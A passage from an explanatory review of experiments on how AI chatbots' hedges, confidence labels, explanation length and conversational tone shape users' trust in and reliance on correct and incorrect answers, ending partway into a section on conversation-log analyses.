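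In the answer-by-answer comparison, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect. It lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points and of right answers by about 12, while the first-person hedge lowered acceptance by about 8 points for wrong answers and 3 for right ones. By contrast, first-person hedges seemed stronger in the comparison between groups.

A possible reason is that reading "I'm not sure" on some answers made people warier of the rest, while "it's not clear" affected only the answers that contained it. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, 56% of the first-person group accepted its answer, compared with 67% of both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges.

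Participants' explanations fit this reading. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often said that the question was hard or that the system had found conflicting or unreliable information. Unlike a hedge about the evidence, which applies to one question, a hedge about the speaker gives a reason to doubt everything the speaker says. This would also explain why only the first-person group became less willing to use the system, much as people rate human advisers lower when they say they are "not sure". This explanation is a guess based on small differences, but it would be easy to test.

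The table also shows that hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones, even though they were placed at random and so gave no information about which answers were wrong. This is probably because some people responded to the hedges by checking the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Someone who looks up an answer will usually confirm it if it is right and may reject it if it is wrong. So even a hedge unrelated to an answer's accuracy can help by prompting a search.

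People's reports of their own checking may be unreliable, though. In the raw data, participants said about two-thirds of the time that they had based their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked a link only about a third of the time. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

Some people did not take the hedges as a reason to check. Most of the 186 people who saw them thought the system could not answer that particular question, but a few thought it was hedging to avoid liability or to seem more human.

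### Degrees of doubt

Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without a hedge. *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) compared wording that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Its 156 participants received simulated AI advice while playing Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on a grid a one-word clue refers to. Medium uncertainty produced the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, regardless of how accurate the advice was.

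The performance result may be partly due to the game. Any fluent speaker can judge whether a clue fits a word, so a mild hedge may have encouraged players to use their own judgment without ignoring the AI's help. People who ask about a drug dose usually can't judge the answer themselves.

The result for trust is less reassuring. If mild doubt earns the most trust whether the advice is good or bad, the maker of a poor system could make it more popular by giving every answer the same modest tone. Users would trust the system more without getting better at spotting its errors. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty, but say accuracy should come first, especially when tasks are hard or the AI isn't very capable.

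### Hedges and boosters in five languages

Kim and colleagues warn that people may read hedges differently in other languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou studied how models use hedges and boosters in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and how people respond to them in all of these except Mandarin.

Models rarely add phrases that express certainty or uncertainty unless a prompt asks for them. The researchers showed each model ten sample answers, five that sounded certain and five that sounded uncertain, and had it answer 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in the same style. They did this three times in each language, with different sample questions each time. Crowdworkers then sorted the phrases into weak certainty ("I think"), moderate certainty ("It is most likely") and strong certainty ("I am 100%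 sure it is"). Here, weak and moderate phrases are hedges and strong ones are boosters.

Although half the sample answers sounded uncertain, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used weak phrases in only about 4% of its answers in English and 9% in French, compared with 59% in Japanese. Boosters made up 42% of its answers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These differences broadly match linguists' findings that people hedge more in Japanese and use more boosters in German and Mandarin. The prompts differed only in language, so the model seems to have picked up each language's habits. Because the prompt demanded such phrases, these percentages don't show how often people encounter them in ordinary chats.

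To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 French-English bilinguals, 45 German-English bilinguals and 45 Japanese-English bilinguals. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?" Under each question was only the beginning of an AI answer, such as "I think it's…", so participants had only that phrase to go on when choosing whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. Because the same people responded in both languages, a difference between the languages can't be explained simply by one group being more trusting.

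| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answers that were wrong | 19.0% | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o's boosted answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Participants' reliance on boosters | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated overreliance on boosted answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

Participants relied on answers with boosters most in Japanese. The same people also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that speakers discount them. German speakers relied on answers with boosters less in German than in English, while French speakers treated French and English much alike.

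Participants relied even more on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is…", than on answers with boosters like "definitely". A model that never uses boosters can therefore mislead readers just as much as one that uses them often. Readers seem to assume that an answer without a hedge didn't need one, and models leave hedges out by default.

The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it. For Japanese, 14.9% of boosted answers were wrong and participants relied on 78.9% of boosters, which gives 11.7%. Rathi and colleagues call this the overreliance risk, and it is nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. They conclude that hedging more in Japanese doesn't protect Japanese speakers.

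That conclusion goes further than the calculation, which covers only boosted answers. The total number of errors a Japanese speaker accepts also depends on how often the model uses boosters in Japanese and how often people accept its hedged errors. The calculation also combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography questions for which nobody saw an answer. A reader who saw a strange answer might reject it however confident it sounded. Still, the experiment gives good reason to think that a well-chosen English hedge won't keep its effect when translated.

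### Labels, percentages and sources

A chatbot can also show confidence outside the text of its answer, for example with a label or a percentage underneath. *When Should I Trust This?*, published in October 2026, studied this through interviews, a survey and a large experiment.

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. All wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source the chatbot cited. One thought a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, saying "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

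Suppose an answer contains 20 statements and carries the label "85% confident". One user may think the answer has a 15% chance of being wrong. Another may think three of the statements are wrong, and a third may think three have no support in the source, which may itself be mistaken. A fourth may think the chatbot has already checked the answer and see no reason to check anything. The designer can't know how a user will interpret the number. Eight young people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but they are enough to show that people can understand "85%" differently.

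The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Most said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health (79%), legal matters (77%) or finances (72%). But when they checked answers, they mostly looked online or read the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways to check.

In the experiment, 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a correct answer. Others saw advice to water the plant every day, a calculation that multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

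The researchers tested six designs, one of which had no indicator. Three showed confidence: "high" or "low" in a small label, the same words in a more prominent bubble, or a figure of 85% or 30%. The fifth showed icons for the chatbot's sources, and the sixth combined those icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that few sources gave the same instructions.

Participants rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 on average and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). This is a small difference, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. So a confidence marker that the researchers assigned without regard to the truth affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Even answers with a low-confidence marker were rated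 above the midpoint of the scale on average.

The markers had much the same effect on right and wrong answers. A low-confidence marker made people a little more doubtful of the advice they read, even when it was good.

After participants rated their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it, the next screen told them whether it had been right, and they rated both again. The six designs had produced small differences in the first ratings. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with a simple label than with a percentage, for example, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Those differences disappeared once participants knew whether the answer was correct. Trust ratings for correct and incorrect answers then differed by nearly two standard deviations.

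Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence marker and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The paper treats this as a sign that people judge confident errors more harshly, which would fit the experiments with human witnesses. But people trusted the confident answers more to begin with, so the larger drop may only have brought trust in them down to the same level as the others. Mock jurors ended up trusting a mistaken witness less if the witness had sounded confident, but these figures don't establish that the same is true of a chatbot.

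### Why the effects differ in size

Hedges changed what many of Kim and colleagues' participants did, while the markers in the 2026 experiment barely changed what people thought. Much of this difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate the system's general trustworthiness, and the ratings were almost identical with no hedges (3.90 out of 5) and with first-person hedges (3.86). Those ratings alone would not have revealed the nine-point difference in accuracy, because people can decide to look something up without changing their opinion of the source.

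Participants in the 2026 experiment had no decision to make. They couldn't follow a link or act on the advice, so a "low confidence" marker could influence little besides a rating. The paper suggests that this may have made the effects smaller. Participants also saw only one answer each, whereas those in the medical experiment saw hedged and unhedged answers in the same session. A hedge probably means more to someone who has just read an answer without one.

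The position of the hedge may matter too. Kim and colleagues replaced the first word of the answer with a hedge, which people could hardly overlook, while most of the indicators in the 2026 experiment appeared beneath a complete answer. Rathi and colleagues showed people only the phrase, without an answer, which should maximize the phrase's influence.

The effect of stakes is harder to judge, because nobody in these experiments was asking about their own health. In the 2026 experiment, people rated medical answers as less accurate regardless of the confidence indicator, and the indicators seemed to affect ratings of those answers less. Every version of the medical answer, including the high-confidence one, ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional. Participants may already have been cautious, so a low-confidence indicator made less difference.

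### Hedging the wrong answers

All of these experiments placed hedges at random, so none could show what happens when hedges appear mainly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with 210 people in the United Kingdom.

Participants judged recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it from 24 similar-looking ones. They took the person's role and, after reading each of the AI's messages, said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time in these recordings.

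| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Messages with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges where the model reported doubt | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original messages and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description of the piece helped, because they could compare it with what the person had asked for. Poelitz and colleagues then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of wrong moves fell by another 21 points, while acceptance of right moves fell by only 5. Participants could then tell right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.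 The researchers kept the messages with descriptions almost equal in length, since length can also affect trust.

Hedging this way requires knowing which answers are wrong, and a real model doesn't have that information. For a more realistic version, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added the same hedge whenever its estimates were spread widely across the pieces. Of the 42 moves they hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging moves at random would have done almost as well.

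These hedges made the AI sound just as unsure as the well-placed ones did, but they were much less useful. When a move was hedged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49% for right moves and from 57% to 41% for wrong ones, though the second drop could have been due to chance. Participants also accepted slightly more of the unhedged wrong moves, perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as a good sign.

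A short calculation shows how accurate hedges need to be. Let e be the share of hedged answers that are wrong. Let G be the number of points by which a hedge lowers acceptance of a wrong answer, and L the number of points by which it lowers acceptance of a right one. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, hedges do more good than harm when

e × G > (1 − e) × L, or e > L / (L + G)

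For the first-person hedges in the medical experiment, L was about 3 and G about 8, so the hedges were worth adding if at least about 26% of the hedged answers were wrong. For the impersonal hedges, L was about 12 and G about 15, so the threshold was about 43%. For the puzzle hedges based on the model's own reports, L was 38 and G was 16, so the threshold was 70%. Since 69% of those hedged moves were wrong, the hedges roughly broke even. These figures come from small groups and could easily shift by several points.

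The thresholds differ partly because the medical participants could look up answers they doubted, while the puzzle participants had no outside source. An unnecessary hedge often only slowed the medical participants down. With impersonal hedges, they spent an average of 2.23 minutes on a hedged question and 1.84 on an unhedged one. A hedge on a right move often led the puzzle participants to reject or question it.

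The threshold also depends on the stakes. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold becomes L / (L + kG). For example, if following a wrong dose is five times as bad as ignoring a right one, the threshold for the impersonal hedge falls from 43% to about 13%. A model that hedges every medical answer but is wrong 5% of the time would still be below that threshold.

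## Length, fluency and friendly tone as signs of reliability

A hedge is only a few words of an answer, and the other words also affect how reliable the answer seems. Maynard warns that fluency is a weaker sign of reliability in a language model than in a person. A model can write a full, polished explanation even for an answer it gives only half the time when asked the same question repeatedly.

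### Two gaps between readers and the model

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". They then had the model explain its answer, showed people the explanation without the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

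In the paper's made-up example, a model gives option C a 46% chance and then writes an explanation that leaves the reader 95% sure of C. By then the model's task is to explain why the answer is C, and it doesn't have to mention that the chance of C being right was close to even.

The first experiment used models' default explanations, and its 122 participants each judged 40 answers. Steyvers and colleagues compared the participants' confidence with the model's in two ways.

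The calibration gap is the difference between how well readers' confidence and the model's internal confidence match the share of answers that are right. To measure each, the researchers sorted answers into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence − share right|

n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of 30 answers, of which 18 are right, and 55% sure of another 10, of which 5 are right. The first bin is off by 30 points and the second by 5, so the error is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.24. A perfectly calibrated reader would score 0.

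For all three models tested, readers' calibration error was much larger than the model's. Readers of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had an error of about 0.29. On multiple-choice questions, the readers were mostly too confident. The error was nearly the same for people who expected to get at least about half of a topic's questions right (0.289) as for the rest (0.292).

Some of this gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers used to a more accurate chatbot would overestimate these answers however carefully they read them. Someone who trusts every answer will be badly calibrated if half are wrong, but fairly well calibrated if only 5% are. Newer, more accurate models can therefore shrink the calibration gap even if readers get no better at spotting the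 remaining errors.

Discrimination measures how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Guessing would score 50%, and a score of 100% would mean every right answer got a higher confidence rating than every wrong one. The discrimination gap is the difference between the score for readers' confidence and the score for the model's internal confidence.

| Model and questions | Model's answers that were right | Discrimination by internal confidence | Discrimination by readers | Gap |
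|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 75.1% | 58.9% | 16.2 points |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 74.6% | 60.2% | 14.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 78.1% | 59.2% | 18.9 points |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing. The model's probabilities helped indicate which answers might be wrong, but its default explanations conveyed little of that information.

### Longer explanations

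In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the answers shown to another 179 people. Each answer began by expressing low, medium or high confidence, as in "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long answers had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while answers with no explanation had about 9.

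Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain, but also when the answer was longer. The data were 25 times as likely if confidence differed between long and short explanations as they would be if it didn't, and over 100 times as likely if it differed between short explanations and none.

Long explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data favoured no real difference by about four to one.

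Longer answers raised participants' confidence whether the answers were right or wrong. People can reasonably prefer an answer that comes with reasons, but these models could write reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones, and most participants didn't know enough about the subjects to judge those reasons.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes of overconfident explanations. Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones, so models may learn to sound more convincing than they should. Or a model may simply continue with text that fits the answer it has already written. The experiments didn't test either idea.

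### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, they set two confidence cut-offs and kept only the ratings for "not sure" wording below the lower cut-off, "somewhat sure" wording between the two, and "sure" wording above the higher one.

Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although readers generally remained less well calibrated than the model. Better discrimination is expected, because the models' internal confidence already separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well and the wording had already changed readers' confidence. Matching the wording to the internal confidence should therefore help.

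This simulation can't show how people would respond to a model that always matched its wording to its confidence. Participants saw low-confidence wording on strong and weak answers alike, so they couldn't learn to treat "I am not sure" as a useful warning. With a consistent model, they might come to take the phrase more seriously.

Wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants judge the model, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also picked an answer themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

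In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person hedges improved people's answers, but those participants could search the web and had only two options. If a yes-or-no answer has a 46% chance of being right, the opposite answer is more likely to be right. But if one of four options has a 46% chance and the model rated the other three lower, it is still the best choice, so a reader who knows nothing else about the subject should give that answer while doubting it.

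### Fluent errors and friendly chatbots

According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, its communication scientists found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

The systems in that comparison differ in both style and accuracy, so their equal ratings have two possible explanations. Users may have marked the eloquent system down for its errors and up by the same amount for its eloquence. Or they may have missed the errors and given little credit for eloquence, since otherwise that system would have scored higher. The first explanation fits the university's conclusion that fluent language made the faulty chatbot credible. If it is right, fluency can restore trust even among people who have some sense that the answers are wrong.

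Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a conversational style on 477 people in a preregistered experiment. Participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. According to McVerry's Penn State news article about the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), one false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

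People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar explain that people usually think of machines as mechanical, unable to make subjective judgments or detect emotions, and that a conversational style keeps this idea from coming to mind. If so, the extra trust is misplaced, because an assistant that seems to understand feelings is no more likely to be right about chemotherapy.

Because the chatbot always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether its conversational style made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. The style might also have made them believe correct advice more readily, in which case it would help people when the chatbot was right and harm them when it was wrong.

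The experiment also compared four ways of handling verification:

- no verification option
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that users could click to check the information
- a button that they had to click before continuing

McVerry reports that nearly half of participants checked the information when they had the option, and that trust fell only among those who clicked a button. Seeing the icon alone did not lower trust. This fits Kubsch's doubts about standing notices such as "AI can make mistakes".

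People who chose to check may have been more sceptical from the start, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The compulsory button is a fairer test of the tool because both trusting and sceptical users had to click it.

Style may matter less when people already have views on a subject. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, analysed conversations in which American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Replies with a more positive tone and richer content tended to get higher credibility ratings. But the ratings were more closely related to differences between users, including whether they accepted the scientific consensus and how familiar they were with ChatGPT. These are correlations from conversations that users helped to shape, so they don't show that a positive tone caused the higher ratings.

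### A hedge inside a long answer

Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment is the best evidence here on how a hedge affects readers of a long answer, because it varied both hedging and length. Hedging lowered readers' confidence, and greater length raised it.

Suppose a reader gives a short, unhedged answer an 80% chance of being right. A hedge takes off 25 points, and a long explanation adds 10. The reader therefore gives a hedged answer 55% if it is short and 65% if it is long. A reader who checks anything below 60% will check the short answer but not the long one, even though the hedge is the same. The long answer would need a stronger hedge to prompt a check.

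This example assumes that the two effects are additive. A long explanation might also weaken the hedge, for instance if readers have forgotten the opening words by the time they finish. The main analysis tested wording and length separately, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

Testing whether a long explanation changes the effect of a hedge would take a much larger experiment. If it halved the effect, researchers would need about nine times as many participants to detect that change as to detect the hedge's average effect. The same problem applies to studies that combine hedges with a friendly tone. A master's thesis at Aalborg University examined both a chatbot's level of certainty and the way it presented itself, with only 24 participants.

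A long answer can also undermine its own hedge by giving a bad reason for it. One question in the Steyvers experiment asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is their velocity. For the long, low-confidence version, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to express doubt. It began by doubting the correct answer ("I am not completely sure that the answer is [A]") and argued that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. It ended by agreeing that they would have the same velocity.

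Each question in this experiment had a single answer, so readers knew what "I am not sure" referred to. But a long reply about a medicine might give a dose, two side effects and a warning about alcohol. If it opens with "I'm not sure", the reader can't tell which of these to check. A hedge beside the doubtful claim would be more precise, but it would be easier to miss than one in the first few words. The experiment can't show which placement would work better, because its hedged answers always opened with the hedge.

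A first-person hedge may also make a chatbot seem friendlier, since "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" sounds more conversational than a bare "Yes". That style could restore some of the trust lost by admitting doubt, on Liao and Sundar's account. Kim and colleagues' participants still relied less on answers with such hedges, so any gain from the friendlier tone was too small to offset the effect of the expressed doubt.

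### Credibility ratings and real decisions

Participants risk nothing by rating a claim as credible. Someone deciding whether to have chemotherapy would probably talk to a doctor and have time to reconsider, so the ratings in Liao and Sundar's study can't show how many people would choose ginger instead. The ratings may be a better guide to how people handle minor questions, which they often settle without asking anyone else.

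Low ratings don't guarantee that people will reject the advice, either, as Sah and colleagues' experiment with overconfident advisers suggests.

One prompt in an experiment also can't show how often people would check answers in daily life. Liao and Sundar gave participants a verification button, and about half of those who could choose whether to use it still didn't. Outside the experiment, a user would have to find a reliable source and read it, and might already have asked many other questions that evening.

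Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers. They also recorded which answers people chose, but only in the multiple-choice experiments. Participants already chose the model's answers 82% of the time, often because they had no better idea, so longer explanations could not have changed their choices much.

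## How users respond to AI confidence over many exchanges

Most experiments on AI hedges tested people who were new to the system. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may learn how far to trust its confidence. If users reliably learned this, a badly calibrated model would do little lasting harm, because they would read its "90%" as something lower. People can learn this within minutes when they find out immediately whether each answer was right. But chatbot users seldom find out so quickly, and records of their conversations show only a weak link between a model's hedges and what users say next.

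### Fifty rounds with immediate feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge an AI's answers over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for a second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%, and said whether they thought the answer was right. They found out immediately whether they had judged correctly, and earned a cent if they had. There were actually equal numbers of each colour, so participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

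The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. The AI was right half the time in all four, but its confidence followed different patterns. The confidence figures below are medians derived from the researchers' settings.

| AI's confidence | Median on right answers | Median on wrong answers | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
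| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the first ten rounds with the overconfident AI, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

Participants could correct for the AI's overconfidence because its confidence was still reliably higher when it was right. They only had to learn to accept answers above about 75% confidence instead of 50%. Someone who used the best cutoff from the start would have judged 97% of answers correctly.

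Real models' confidence is a much less reliable guide to which answers are right than this simulated AI's. In the earlier experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78% for discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The simulated AI would score nearly 100%. The experiment with the simulated AI shows that people can adjust to a confidence scale that runs too high or too low, but they would probably find it harder to learn from one that often gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

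### A model of how people learn

Li and Steyvers describe how participants turned the AI's stated confidence into a belief about its accuracy with this equation:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the stated confidence and v is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The equation converts both into log-odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers the participant's estimate regardless of the AI's confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly the estimate responds to the AI's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every percentage at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores the percentages, and someone with a negative w trusts an answer less when the AI is more confident in it.

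Participants started with average values of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. When the AI stated 50%, the last term was zero, so the log-odds of v were 0.60, a chance of about 65%. When it stated 90%, they were 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20, or about 2.12, a chance of about 89%. A stated 30% gave a chance of about 50%. New users took high confidence almost at face value and read low confidence as higher than stated. This helps explain their early trouble with the overconfident AI, whose wrong answers typically came with a stated confidence of 50%.

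After each round, the participant compares v with what happened. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

where α and β are learning rates, which can differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose the overconfident AI states 90% in the first round and is wrong. The participant had expected an 89% chance of a right answer, so g − v is −0.89. In this condition, the estimated rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b falls from 0.60 to about 0.19 and w from 0.69 to about 0.59. The participant will now read a stated 90% as about 82%, and a stated 50% as about 55%.

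By round 50, average baseline trust in the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9, a level at which participants would treat a stated 50% as about 13%. For the underconfident AI, it had risen to 2.5, at which they would treat a stated 50% as about 92%. The model correctly predicted 75% of participants' individual decisions.

The equations imply a small change of mind after every round, but people may learn less smoothly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 rounds in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each round, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how accurate they expected it to be. In 67.3% of rounds, the reported figure didn't change. The average report moved about half as far as Bayesian updating would have moved it, but the reports that did change moved nearly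 the full distance. Some participants may have changed their minds slightly without changing the number, so these results don't rule out gradual learning. They do suggest that the average can change smoothly even when individual reports stay the same in many rounds.

Participants had the most trouble when the AI's confidence was reversed. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 rounds was no higher than 60%. In the reversed condition, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. These non-learners ended with an average w of about zero, meaning they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but hadn't started treating it as a bad one. Those who did learn reached an average of −2.15. A chatbot that is usually wrong when it sounds sure would be very unusual, so the result matters mainly because it shows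 a limit on what people can learn. They adjust easily to confidence that is too high or too low, but many can't learn to read it in reverse within 50 rounds.

### Learning from phrases and sudden mistakes

People can also learn what an AI's phrases mean. In an experiment for *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants played 50 rounds of a game with an AI agent that answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries, using phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look it up. They received feedback after each round.

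When Marvin used boosters only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, participants learned the pattern almost perfectly. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of answers with boosters and about 1% of those with hedges. Another group saw five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds, then reliable wording. Their decisions were right 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. A third group saw five right answers with hedges in the early rounds, and their accuracy recovered to 98% in the later ones. Each group had only 25 people, but the gap between 86% and 98% is large.

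Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found similar damage when a simulated AI gave its confidence as a percentage. Participants bet up to 10 cents a round on whether the AI was right. After ten ordinary rounds, some participants saw five confident errors, followed by 45 more ordinary rounds. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 among participants who never saw such errors, and 78% of their bets were correct, compared with 89%. Right answers given with low confidence reduced bets less but hurt earnings nearly as much.

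These lasting effects seem to conflict with Li and Steyvers' results, in which people recovered fully from an overconfident AI. Those participants probably recovered because the AI was overconfident in the same way throughout, so they could learn one rule and keep using it. Marvin and the betting AI made a burst of confident errors and then stopped. Participants couldn't know that the errors were over, so it was reasonable to stay cautious. Phrases are also harder to adjust for than percentages. A user can learn to require 75% confidence instead of 50% before accepting an answer, but if "I'm certain" appears on both right and wrong answers, no cutoff will separate them.

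### Learning without feedback

In all these experiments, participants soon found out whether the AI had been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. In one experiment, students had five short conversations about science and reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for either the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time. In the fifth, it always tried to talk the student out of a correct answer that the student had been very sure of.

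Students who had received feedback gave in to the previously reliable assistant 67% of the time and to the one that had been wrong four times in a row 21% of the time. Students without feedback gave in 38% and 48% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance, so the earlier wrong answers did not measurably protect them.

In an earlier experiment without feedback, students estimated that the always-wrong assistant had made more false statements than the always-right one. In the last conversation, they still adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

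These students had no financial incentive to be accurate, and few chatbots deliberately argue for wrong answers. The experiment also varied how often the assistant was right, not how it hedged. But learning what a hedge means should be harder than learning how often an assistant is right, because the user also has to remember which right and wrong answers contained the hedge.

Jones and colleagues explain why chatbot users seldom get such feedback. People mostly ask about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application could have many causes. Some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer. A user who found out the truth about one answer in twenty would need to ask 1,000 questions to get as much feedback as Li and Steyvers' participants got in about nine minutes. The model might also be retired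 before then. Jones and colleagues had to use GPT-5 in their final experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

Developers could try to help users recognise miscalibration without waiting for them to learn from mistakes. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most participants who received such help could tell that an AI was overconfident or underconfident, but they trusted both less than participants without help did. Lower trust makes sense for an overconfident AI, but an underconfident one is right more often than its stated confidence suggests. Li and Steyvers' participants, who learned from feedback, came to trust the underconfident AI more.

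### What users say after a hedged answer

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, to see how people respond outside the laboratory. Some came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public. The rest came from WildChat, whose contributors had agreed to let researchers collect their ChatGPT conversations.

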